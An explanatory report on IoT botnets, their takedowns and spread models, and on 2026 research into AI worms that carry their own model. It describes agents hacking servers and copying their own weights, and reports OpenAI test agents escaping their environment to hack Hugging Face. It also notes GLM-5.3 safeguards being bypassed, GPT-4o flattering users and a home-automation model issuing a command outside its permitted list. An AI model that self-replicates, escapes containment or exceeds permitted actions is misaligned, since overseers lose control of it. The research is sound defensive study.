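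Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016. Each infected device tried random internet addresses until it found another device that accepted remote logins. It then tried ten username and password combinations from a list of 62, many of them factory settings that owners had never changed. When one worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. Britain and California later banned such default passwords.

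*Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, measured the botnet's spread by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for its probes, which had a recognisable pattern. Mirai infected about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and then levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. Over seven months the probes came from 55.4 million addresses, but the botnet never had more than about 600,000 devices at once. Because devices' addresses change over time, counting addresses would have overstated the botnet's peak size about 90-fold. Counts of other botnets may be too high for the same reason.

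Mirai's operators used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices send a target so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. In September 2016 an attack of 620 gigabits per second took the security news site Krebs on Security offline for almost four days, according to the site's article *‘Satori’ IoT Botnet Operator Pleads Guilty* (2019). On 21 October another attack disrupted Dyn, which helped browsers find the servers of Twitter, Netflix and other large sites, making them hard to reach for much of the day.

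Someone published Mirai's source code on a hacking forum three weeks before the attack on Dyn. The botnet that attacked Dyn used different control servers from the original. Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 groups of control servers with no infrastructure in common, which suggests that several operators were competing for the same devices. Together, the operators launched more than 15,000 attacks in about five months.

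One new version of Mirai exploited a flaw in how some routers handled the remote-management protocol TR-069. It helped push Mirai to its peak in late November and disrupted service for about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. Deutsche Telekom soon patched its routers, and within two weeks the European networks were no longer among those with the most infections.

Three young men pleaded guilty in 2017 to creating Mirai, but anyone could still use the code. Satori, a descendant of Mirai, controlled about 100,000 devices, and its developers infected up to 700,000 as they improved and renamed it. One of those developers pleaded guilty in 2019. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) described another descendant ten years after the original.

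### Why slow cleaning leads to reinfection

A simple model from epidemiology describes how such a botnet grows:

d*I*/d*t* = *βI*(1 − *I*/*N*) − *γI*

Here *I* is the number of infected devices at time *t*, and d*I*/d*t* is how fast that number is changing. *N* is the number of devices that the malware can infect, including those already infected. *β* is the number of devices that each infected device infects per day when almost all devices are still clean. The factor (1 − *I*/*N*) slows the growth as fewer clean devices remain. *γ* is the rate of cleaning, and a device stays infected for an average of 1/*γ*, which is ten days if *γ* is 0.1 per day. A cleaned device can be infected again because cleaning doesn't remove the flaw.

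At the start, *I* is tiny compared with *N*, so the equation becomes approximately:

d*I*/d*t* ≈ (*β* − *γ*)*I*

The outbreak therefore grows only if *β* is greater than *γ*. If it does, the number of infected devices is multiplied by *e*^((*β* − *γ*)*t*) after time *t*. Setting this equal to 2 gives the doubling time:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ (*β* − *γ*), where ln 2 ≈ 0.693

Antonakakis and colleagues estimated Mirai's early doubling time at 76 minutes, which makes *β* − *γ* about 13 per day. The outbreak grew less regularly than the model predicts. It went from 834 devices in the first minute to 11,000 within ten minutes, then took most of a day to reach 64,500, doubling every eight hours or slightly less on average. A scan from a single address earlier that night may have given the attackers an initial list of targets.

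Growth stops when devices are being infected as fast as they are being cleaned, which happens at *I* = *N*(1 − *γ*/*β*). The table shows the results for one million vulnerable devices and a *β* of 1 per day.

| Average time before cleaning | *γ* per day | Early doubling time | Infected in the long run | Cleaned and reinfected each day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 0.05 | 17.5 hours | 950,000 | 47,500 |
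| 10 days | 0.1 | 18.5 hours | 900,000 | 90,000 |
| 2 days | 0.5 | 33 hours | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 day | 1 | No growth | 0 | 0 |

Cleaning devices after 10 days instead of 20 takes nearly twice as much work each day but reduces the number of infected devices by only about 5%. Most of the extra work goes into cleaning devices that the malware soon infects again.

Restarting a device removed Mirai but left the password unchanged. If owners had restarted their devices once a day on average (*γ* = 1), a doubling time of 76 minutes would have meant a *β* of about 14, with 93% of the vulnerable devices infected at any one time. With the slower doubling time of eight hours, about 68% would have been infected.

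Patching works better because it removes the device from the pool of targets. This reduces *N*, and also *β*, because an infected device that tries random addresses finds fewer victims. If a share *p* of the devices gets the patch, both fall by that share, and the outbreak dies out once *p* exceeds 1 − *γ*/*β*. When cleaning takes ten days, more than 90% of the devices in the example need the patch for the outbreak to die out. If 40% never get it, about 300,000 devices stay infected.

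### VPNFilter and spying through routers

In May 2018 Cisco reported that malware called VPNFilter had infected at least 500,000 routers and network storage devices in at least 54 countries. The attackers probably got in through default passwords and flaws that were already public. The US and British governments attributed VPNFilter to Russian military intelligence.

A router handles all the internet traffic of a home or office, so it is more useful to a spy than a camera is. The VPNFilter malware could steal passwords from that traffic, look for messages to industrial equipment and destroy the router's firmware on command. The known damage was small. Ukraine's security service reported stopping an attack on a plant that supplied chlorine for water treatment, and no large-scale use of the destructive command became public.

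Restarting a router removed most of the VPNFilter malware, but a small core survived and could download the rest again. The FBI obtained a court order to take over a web address the core used for downloads, then asked owners to restart their routers. When infected routers restarted, they contacted the FBI's server, which let investigators locate them. But the core remained on the routers and could accept direct messages from the attackers. More than two years later, the security company Trend Micro still found thousands of infected devices.

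By then the attackers had moved to new malware, Cyclops Blink, which US and British agencies exposed in February 2022. WatchGuard, whose firewalls were among the infected devices, published a removal tool, but weeks later most of the infected firewalls still had the malware. In March the FBI used a warrant to remove it from the firewalls that the attackers were using as control servers. This cut the attackers off from thousands of other infected devices but left the malware on them.

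### Mozi and control without a central server

The Mozi botnet, which appeared in 2019, passed instructions between infected devices over a peer-to-peer network like the one BitTorrent uses to share files, so it had no central server for police to seize. The devices accepted only instructions signed with the operators' secret key, just as a phone accepts only updates signed by its vendor.

The Mozi botnet infected routers and video recorders through weak passwords and known flaws. The Chinese security company 360 Netlab counted about 1.5 million infected devices. According to IBM, Mozi accounted for nearly 90% of the connected-device traffic the company monitored between October 2019 and June 2020. Mozi's operators could use it to launch DDoS attacks and steal data, but these figures don't show how much harm it did.

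Netlab reported in 2021 that Chinese police had arrested the creators of the Mozi botnet. The botnet kept running for another two years because infected devices could keep spreading it without them. In August 2023 its activity collapsed, first in India and a week later in China. The security company ESET traced the collapse to a command, signed with the operators' key, that stopped Mozi, switched off some of each device's remote-access services and left a small program in Mozi's place. ESET suggested that the sender was either Mozi's creators or Chinese authorities who had made them cooperate.

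Mozi's original network hasn't returned at its former scale, but its shutdown would be hard to repeat against operators who keep their key. Kapko (2026) reported in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* that Sality, another peer-to-peer botnet, lasted 23 years before authorities and security experts dismantled it.

### BADBOX 2.0 and devices infected before sale

Changing the password doesn't protect a device that is sold with malware already on it. Some Android devices had BADBOX 2.0 when they left the factory, some downloaded it when the owner first switched them on, and others got it from apps in unofficial stores (Claremont Graduate University, 2025). The security company HUMAN counted more than 1 million infected devices in March 2025, and Google's lawsuit against the operators that July put the number above 10 million.

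The operators made money from fake clicks on advertisements and from residential proxies. A residential proxy service lets paying customers send traffic through a household's internet connection, so the traffic seems to come from that home. Criminals use such services to hide their location when they break into accounts.

HUMAN, Google and others disrupted part of BADBOX 2.0 in March 2025 by redirecting traffic from about half a million devices to servers that the attackers didn't control. The malware remained on the devices. Google's higher count came four months later and may reflect better measurement as well as growth.

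Google announced a similar case in November 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) concluded with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese manufacturer, had deliberately put a backdoor in more than 1.3 million TV boxes and sold access to criminals. Videostrong's products passed Google's certification tests because the malicious code loaded only after the first startup, according to IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026). If the owner removes the backdoor, it reinstalls itself from the firmware at the next restart.

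Google took legal action against the domains and servers that Videostrong used, and disrupted those of Videostrong's criminal customers. It expected this to cut off at least 10 million more devices, because the customers had also spread their malware in other ways. But as of 8 November, Google had published no instructions for removing XCPE from boxes already sold, according to anoni.net's *Preloaded backdoors and residential proxies on home Android TV boxes* (2026).

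The growth model needs changing for these botnets, because they can grow without one device infecting another. If shops sell *s* infected boxes a day, and owners throw them away at a rate *γ*, the equation is:

d*I*/d*t* = *s* − *γI*

The number of infected boxes settles at *s*/*γ*, the number sold each day divided by the fraction taken out of use each day. If people keep a box for three years, sales of about 1,200 a day are enough to sustain a botnet of 1.3 million. There is no threshold below which the outbreak dies out by itself, so stopping sales matters most. Google has barred Videostrong from making certified Android devices, but boxes already in homes could stay there for years.

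### Aisuru and Kimwolf

Aisuru appeared in August 2024 and at first infected devices such as routers and cameras. About a year later its operators began infecting Android TV boxes with a separate program called Kimwolf, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

Home routers normally stop outside computers from contacting the devices behind them. The Kimwolf botnet got around this protection through residential proxy services, which route their customers' traffic through home devices running proxy software. The attackers could use these connections like any other customer, and a flaw in many of the services let them reach other devices on the same home network, including TV boxes that accepted commands without a password.

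By December 2025 Kimwolf had about 1.8 million devices, according to Digital Watch's *New Kimwolf Android botnet linked to a record-breaking DDoS attacks*, and in January Krebs on Security reported more than 2 million. By March, Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, had more than 3 million in total, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the size of Mirai's attack on Krebs on Security. The operators sold access to other criminals, some attackers demanded payment from victims, and some victims reported losses of tens of thousands of dollars.

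Court documents attribute more than 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, 90,000 to JackSkid, 25,000 to Kimwolf and 1,000 to Mossad. The number of separate attacks may be lower, because operators often repeat a command. Antonakakis and colleagues grouped 64,000 recorded Mirai commands into about 15,000 attacks.

Takedowns disrupted Kimwolf's control domains twice in December 2025, but the botnet recovered. In January 2026 Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy services, published the flaw Kimwolf was using. Dozens of proxy companies then fixed their networks, which helped break the botnet into much smaller pieces, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). On 19 March US authorities seized domains and servers belonging to all four botnets, while police in Canada and Germany acted against the suspected operators.

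In May 2026, Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old Ottawa man on suspicion of building and running the Kimwolf botnet (Krebs on Security, *Alleged Kimwolf Botmaster ‘Dort’ Arrested, Charged in U.S. and Canada*, 2026). Investigators had linked him to it through internet addresses, account details, payments and messages (Help Net Security, *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation*).

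It isn't clear how far Kimwolf has recovered since then. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* describes a version that finds its control server through a directory on the Ethereum blockchain, where no company can delete the entry. If that fails, it uses the anonymous Tor network. But Unit 42 found this version on 3 February, six weeks before the March seizures, and its report doesn't give how many devices ran it after them. CyberScoop adds that somebody other than the original operators may have written this version.

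### What each takedown depended on

Investigators have used several methods to stop botnets, often in combination.

| Method | Examples | What it depended on | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing control servers or domains | Aisuru, Kimwolf, XCPE | Knowing where they were, and a court or company with power over them | Infected or vulnerable devices |
| Redirecting traffic | VPNFilter, BADBOX 2.0 | Control of an address that the malware contacts, or help from internet providers | The malware |
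| Court-authorised cleaning | Cyclops Blink | A warrant and a safe way into the devices | Devices outside the warrant, and often the flaw |
| Action by internet providers | Mirai | Many infections in a few networks, and the ability to patch or filter | Devices on other networks |
| Arrests | Mirai, Satori, Mozi, Kimwolf | Identifying the operators, and police willing to act where they lived | The code and the devices |
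| Closing the route of infection | Kimwolf | Dozens of proxy companies fixing their services | Devices already infected |
| Sending a signed stop command | Mozi | The operators' key | A small program on each device |

Seizing servers works fastest, since one operation can cut off millions of devices. How long the effect lasts depends on how the malware spreads. Devices infected with Mirai found new targets but needed a central program to infect them, so seizing its servers could also stop new infections. Peer-to-peer malware such as Mozi can keep spreading after a seizure. Even when a seizure stops one botnet, a competitor can take over the same devices. Mirai's operators expected such competition, and their malware shut down rival malware on every device it entered.

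The new Kimwolf version makes domains harder to seize, but its control servers are still ordinary computers. Unit 42 traced 22 of them to one network in Saint Petersburg, so seizing them would probably require Russian cooperation.

Court-authorised malware removal reaches devices whose owners would never have acted, but its effects may not last. In December 2023 the FBI removed malware that Chinese state hackers had installed on hundreds of American routers, most of them too old to receive updates. The Justice Department warned that restarting a router would undo the FBI's protection against reinfection unless the owner took further steps. In the growth model, the operation briefly raised *γ* and left *N* almost unchanged.

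Police can also clean devices through the botnet's own control system. In September 2024 the FBI took over the servers of a botnet with more than 200,000 devices and ordered the malware to disable itself. The US government identified the botnet's operator as Integrity Technology Group, a Chinese company. The company's hacking apparently continued in other forms. Two years later, *US seizes vulnerability scanning and spear phishing tools used by China-sponsored hackers* (Woollacott, 2026) reported a new seizure of tools linked to the company.

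Internet providers may have the best record of reducing infections for long periods. Between September 2016 and February 2017, the number of Mirai infections fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia, 90.2% at Vietnam's VNPT and 80.2% at Claro in Brazil. Together they accounted for about 30% of the total decline across all networks that lost infections. Antonakakis and colleagues inferred from the sharp falls that the providers had probably acted, but didn't confirm this or establish what the providers had done. The method also worked partly because ten networks held 44% of the infections. Reducing a botnet spread evenly over thousands of networks would require far more providers to cooperate.

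Arrests do little for already infected devices, but they can deter new operators and remove skilled ones. They also depend on where the suspects live. Canada arrested the Kimwolf suspect after a joint investigation, while the Russian officers suspected of running VPNFilter remain beyond the reach of police.

### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Most of these botnets used the devices for their internet connections, either to send a lot of traffic in DDoS attacks or to serve as proxies with addresses that looked like ordinary homes. Neither use required much computing. Most of Mirai's devices sent out their probes at less than 250 bytes per second, and the cameras and routers of 2016 had far too little memory for a language model. Attackers got in because of insecure firmware, default passwords and dishonest manufacturers. These weaknesses didn't depend on an AI model, so adding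 one to a well-secured device doesn't by itself recreate Mirai's flaw.

A botnet of a thousand cameras can send a thousand times as much traffic as one camera, but running a small model on each camera would not give the botnet the reasoning ability of a frontier model. The copies could work on many simple tasks at once, such as writing different scam messages to different people, though a criminal could often do that more easily on a rented server.

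There are already partial exceptions. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes a botnet built around an AI agent, although it spreads between exposed servers running Docker, a tool for packaging software, rather than household devices. Control of a device can also give an attacker more than its internet connection. XCPE's operators could install apps, capture the screen and enter keystrokes. On a phone or laptop with a built-in model, the same access could let an attacker run the model on the owner's private files or replace the model with an altered one.

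## Malware that carries its own AI model

Mirai used a fixed list of passwords, and later botnets added fixed sets of known flaws. In 2026 three research groups tested malware that uses a language model to choose what to try next. Each group built part of a worm (a program that copies itself between computers without human help) that could run its model on the machines it infects. None showed a model small enough for cheap household devices spreading between such devices on its own.

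### What a model adds to a worm

An ordinary worm can use only the attacks written into it. In 2017 WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers and disrupted Britain's National Health Service through a flaw that could have been patched months earlier. Such a worm stops spreading once owners have patched every flaw it can use. A worm that carries a language model can examine each target, choose an attack that suits it and try another if the first fails. Patching one flaw then still leaves a computer exposed if it has other weaknesses.

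Malware with its own model also doesn't need an AI provider. An agent (a program that lets a model act through software tools) could copy only its instructions to new machines and keep using a frontier model over the internet, but the provider could refuse its requests or ban its account. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on hijacked computers avoids both risks and doesn't pay for the computing. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that this changes the economics of hacking. Until now, tailoring an attack to one target took an expensive team of experts, while cheap worms worked only on computers with particular flaws.

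A model is more useful to an attacker when the target devices differ. If a million TV boxes all accept commands without a password, an ordinary program can take them over faster than a model can, and without carrying gigabytes of weights. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, calls the threat less novel than it seems, which is probably right for devices like these. Differences between devices can stop a worm that relies on one flaw, but they may only slow a worm that uses a model to adapt to each machine.

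### The Toronto worm

Earlier research suggested that small open-weight models weren't capable enough for this kind of malware. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, broke self-replication down into 201 tasks, such as obtaining computing power and staying on a machine. Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, cite it as one of the studies that dismissed smaller models as a serious threat. They argue that these models reason well enough but know too little, so they designed the software around their worm's model to supply the missing information.

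The researchers released the worm on an isolated virtual network of 33 computers, including Linux servers, Windows machines and connected devices. They had built common real-world security weaknesses into the network. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without steering the worm.

On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained elevated access to 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, a copy seven steps from the original. The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, and The Hacker News (2026) describes the 23.1 hosts as roughly three quarters of those the worm actively targeted.

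A full attack succeeded about 37% of the time, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. If every attempt had an independent 37% chance, at least one of five attempts on the same host would succeed about 90% of the time. But after a week the worm hadn't copied itself to 38% of the hosts, so some of them probably resisted every attack it could generate.

The worm also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. The delay of about six months that Shehada and Qian found for Pixel phones would give a worm like this plenty of time to exploit flaws described in new advisories.

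The worm's model needed a graphics processor (GPU), which most connected devices don't have. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable GPU, it could install the model there, and copies of the worm on weaker devices sent their prompts to that machine. A hijacked thermostat could therefore help the worm spread without running the model itself. The figure of 20.4 hosts is for copies of the worm, which need not include the model.

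Defenders could exploit this dependence on a network with only two or three suitable GPU machines, because disconnecting all of them would leave the other copies of the worm without instructions. Guan and colleagues stress that the worm has no single control point, since any such machine can do the reasoning. Disconnecting GPU machines will become less effective as more phones and laptops become able to run capable models themselves.

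The researchers didn't try to hide the worm and built in features to contain it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a separate assessment from August 2026, the results are stronger evidence that AI worms can adapt than that they can operate unnoticed. The assessment also notes that patching, isolating infected hosts and cancelling stolen passwords still cut off the worm's routes. However, an owner has to close every route into a machine instead of one.

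### Palisade's copies

A month before the Toronto paper, the research group Palisade had tested whether a model could break into a vulnerable server and start a working copy there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report these success rates:

| Model directing the attack | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 6% to 19% |
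| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

The 81% for Opus 4.6 and the 33% for GPT-5.4 are for copying Qwen's weights, not their own. To copy itself, either model would need access to its own weights, which Anthropic and OpenAI keep on their servers. The Qwen models did copy themselves, and a successful copy could repeat the process on another target. In one run, the chain of copies crossed four countries, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

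The result for Qwen3.6-27B matters most for personal devices. The model ran on a single A100, a data-centre chip, but at 4 bits per parameter its weights would take up about 13.5 GB, which would fit in the memory of a well-equipped laptop. The compressed version might not hack as well, and it would run more slowly on a laptop.

### Anthropic's three experiments

Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Their work for Anthropic includes three experiments, each using different models and machines.

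| What they tested | Model | Machines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model across several devices | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 15 real Android TV boxes | 0.39 tokens per second |
| Getting a model running on unfamiliar hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | 9 types of hardware | Worked on 8 |
| Spreading from machine to machine | GLM-5.2 | 8 cloud machines emulating Android devices | Reached all 8 in four of five trials |

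The TV boxes cost about $55 each and had 4 GB of memory. At 4 bits per parameter, the 26-billion-parameter model needs 13 GB for its weights, so no single box could hold it. Each box stored one part of the model, did its share of the calculation and passed the result on. As 林 (2026) points out in *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？* ("Anthropic tests AI copying across devices: how far did the TV-box and cloud experiments get?"), the researchers had bought, connected and configured the boxes themselves. The experiment shows that such devices can run a model together, but not that a model could get onto them.

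A much smaller model fits on one cheap device but makes a less reliable agent. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, tried a 1-billion-parameter model on a home-automation computer with 4 GB of memory. It wrote about 13 tokens per second, faster than Saxton could read. But when Saxton asked it to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list of permitted devices, the model produced the command anyway. A 4-billion-parameter version needed more memory than the computer could spare. Saxton tried only six prompts on one machine, which is too few to measure reliability, but the results show the trade-off a worm's author would face on such hardware.

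The second experiment used hardware ranging from a small Jetson board to a Mac and a computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card. Getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine takes a long series of correct choices, and one mistake can stop the process. The researchers also gave new copies of Qwen3.5-9B code and short notes from earlier copies. Over six generations, the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%, according to 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) ("AI has learned 'parasitic reproduction': Anthropic keeps a large model alive on 15 battered TV boxes"). A worm could improve in this way without anyone retraining its model. Giving the small model access to a frontier model made little difference, because the small model often failed to identify what it needed help with.

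The third experiment came closest to a worm, but GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama3.1-8B, on the eight machines. The researchers also tried smaller models in GLM-5.2's place, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-26B-A4B, which were also used in the other two experiments. According to 林, neither of these two set up even one machine that met the test's criteria. Each could do part of the job, but neither could carry out the parts in sequence.

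### Whether small models will catch up by the end of 2026

A worm can live on devices like these only if its model is small enough to fit and capable enough to install itself on other devices. Zhou and Freeman set the size limit at about 30 billion parameters and the required capability at the level of GLM-5.2, which is itself over the size limit. They estimated that small models had been gaining 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. At that rate, small models would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small models that can replicate themselves might become possible soon afterwards.

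As of early December 2026, that date is still a few weeks away, so it is too early to know whether the projection is correct. A high score on the index wouldn't prove it, because two models with the same score can differ in how well they recover from errors during a long task. A better check would be to run the newest models of up to 30 billion parameters on the same eight-machine test. Even if a small model passed, that would show only that it could spread between machines with no login.

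More capable open-weight models have already appeared, but they don't confirm the projection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, can build complete attacks on software by itself, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's developer, Z.ai, but US government testers also rated GLM-5.3's hacking ability highly. But Fasano and colleagues count GLM-5.3 among frontier models, so its skill doesn't show that a model small enough to run on a few TV boxes has caught up.

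### How much computing a botnet of TV boxes would have

Kimwolf had about two million devices at its peak. Suppose a worm took over that many TV boxes and arranged them in groups of 15, each running one copy of the 26-billion-parameter model at the speed Anthropic measured:

groups = 2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000

total speed = 133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens per second

time for one 1,000-token answer = 1,000 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 2,560 seconds ≈ 43 minutes

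The whole botnet could write about 4.5 million such answers a day, but each answer would still take 43 minutes, however many boxes were added. An agent that needs 50 answers, each depending on the one before, would take about 36 hours. Anthropic's estimate for a single set-up by Qwen3.5-9B on such boxes is similar, at 28 to 51 hours, according to 爱范儿.

爱范儿 also reports that the two million boxes together would have about as much computing power as 40 H100 data-centre chips. That is so little that the botnet's main attraction would be that no company could switch it off.

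### How fast it could spread

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double in days. If it doubles every three days and nothing stops the worm, a single infection would grow to about two million after 21 doublings, or about 63 days. Running out of targets wouldn't slow the worm much, because even if only four million devices were vulnerable, it would reach two million in about 66 days under the growth model for botnets.

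By the same model, people would stop the worm if they cleaned infected devices within about 1.44 doubling times on average.

| Doubling time without cleaning | From one device to two million | Average time before cleaning that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 76 minutes (Mirai's early rate) | 26.5 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 1 day | 21 days | 1.4 days |
| 3 days | 63 days | 4.3 days |
| 7 days | 147 days | 10 days |

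Nobody could have cleaned the devices Mirai infected within two hours. Cleaning devices within four days is realistic for a company that monitors its network, and perhaps for an internet provider that can disconnect infected customers, but not for the owner of a TV box who doesn't know anything is wrong. A slow worm would therefore probably fail on managed devices but could still succeed on abandoned ones.

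Starting from one device is also a simplification, because the worm would have to take over several boxes before it had a working copy of its model. Even the 9-billion-parameter model needs 4.5 GB for its weights at 4 bits per parameter, more than the total memory of one of these boxes. If the worm started with one complete group of 15, it would reach two million boxes after 17 doublings, or 51 days. Each new group would also have to receive about 13 GB of weights and then exchange data continuously. Internet providers could notice that traffic much more easily than Mirai's tiny probes.

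Palisade's public simulator gives a much faster rate for servers. Under ideal conditions, Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, or one doubling every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper bound, not a forecast, according to the blog Live in the Future.

### Objections to the experiments

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, rejected Anthropic's conclusions the day after it published them. He wrote that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the programs had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still "failed to demonstrate the headline".

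Kurtzer is right that the open machines made the test easier. Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman treat their results as an upper bound for this reason, and Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions that the researchers had removed some security steps. The test is therefore a poor guide for phones and laptops, but it is closer to reality for cheap TV boxes, because some ship with the same kind of access open, and Kimwolf's operators used that access.

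All three groups instructed their programs to spread, so the results don't show that a model would spread without being told to. That is a serious gap for anyone worried about an AI system escaping on its own, but it makes little difference to the threat from criminals, who would write the instructions themselves.

The planted flaws are a bigger problem for the Toronto and Palisade studies. Real networks have the same kinds of flaws, but not necessarily on as many machines, and they may have people and software looking for intruders. Live in the Future points out that Palisade's agents faced no intrusion-prevention systems and didn't have to search for machines powerful enough to run the model. The Toronto worm's 62% therefore can't be used as an estimate for an ordinary office, and neither study's success rate would apply to a well-defended one.

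The strongest objection to Anthropic's headline is that the directing model, GLM-5.2, stayed on its own server. *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) lists this among the reasons critics give for saying that the experiments don't show self-replication. Shutting down that server would have stopped the spread, just as police stop some botnets by seizing their control servers. The Llama model on the infected machines was probably too weak to continue alone.

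Palisade's experiment doesn't have this weakness, since Qwen3.6-27B copied its own weights and the copies could carry on. But it ran on data-centre hardware, while Anthropic used cheap devices but had no model that could spread by itself. Answering the critics would take a single experiment that combines a self-spreading model with cheap devices.

Outside experts were also cautious about Palisade's results. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* presents the work more as a sign of how AI hacking tools are developing than as AI escaping human control. It also describes a 2025 paper arguing that being able to copy itself isn't enough to make a system dangerous, and that the system's goals, persistence and access to tools matter far more.

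### Whether such a worm exists outside the laboratory

No worm that carries its own language model is known to have spread in the wild. Zhou and Freeman wrote in October, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", and Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) notes that the research doesn't demonstrate an autonomous AI worm in the wild. The CARBONATO botnet uses an AI agent, but malware can do that by sending requests to a provider instead of carrying its own model.

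The lack of a known case is weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for a fast worm. Mirai infected tens of thousands of devices in its first day, and researchers could see its probes. A worm that doubled every three days would infect only about 1,000 devices in a month, scattered among households that seldom check their TV boxes.

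## How the risk compares with that of a few frontier models

Nobody has yet found a worm with its own language model in the wild, but in July 2026, frontier AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face without any human directing them to. Frontier models are therefore more capable of serious harm than anything that fits on a phone. They are also much easier to stop, at least while they stay on their developers' servers.

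### Six points of comparison

| | A few frontier models | Very many on-device models |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest capability | Can find and combine new flaws to break into real companies | Can write convincing text, but often fail at long tasks |
| Number of copies | Few sets of weights, but thousands of agents at once | No reliable count, possibly hundreds of millions |
| Who can see misuse | The provider, if it looks | Usually only the device's owner |
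| Time to stop | Seconds to hours after a decision | Months for many devices, never for some |
| Correlation of failures | One flaw affects every user until the provider fixes it | One flaw affects every identical copy until each one changes |
| Concentration of power | A few companies, and the governments that can give them orders | Spread among owners, though a few developers supply the models |

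The difference in the number of copies is smaller than it looks, because a frontier model's developer can run many copies of it in parallel. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development: training cut off from the internet, stopping within 35 seconds"). Even a large number of weak devices can have little combined computing power: two million hijacked TV boxes would have about as much as 40 data-centre chips.

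Failures are correlated both among small models on devices and among frontier models, but the provider of a frontier model can stop a failure for every user at once, as OpenAI did when GPT-4o began flattering people.

Central control is the main safety advantage of frontier models, but it also gives a few companies a lot of power. When Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 after a US government order, customers everywhere lost it at once. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed-model companies stood to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Five days later, OpenAI signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic was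 the most prominent company that hadn't signed, though Amodei said he had never advocated a ban. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's security concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers.

On-device models only partly solve this problem. Someone who keeps an open-weight model on a laptop doesn't need a company's permission to use it. But Google chooses the model in Chrome and can replace or delete it, so one company would still control that model even if there were a billion copies.

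### How much computing a harmful campaign needs

Puri tracked how quickly models are shrinking and estimated the computing needed to carry out four kinds of attack with models of up to 30 billion parameters. Each simulation started from a real case to keep its scale realistic.

| Attack | Real case | What the simulation produced | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Ubiquiti, a company that lost more than $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails | 15 to 30 days |
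| Political posts | 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets about Brexit | 50,000 to 100,000 posts | 15 to 30 days |
| Fake nude images | DeepNude, a program downloaded more than 95,000 times in a week | 75,000 to 150,000 images | 50 to 100 days |
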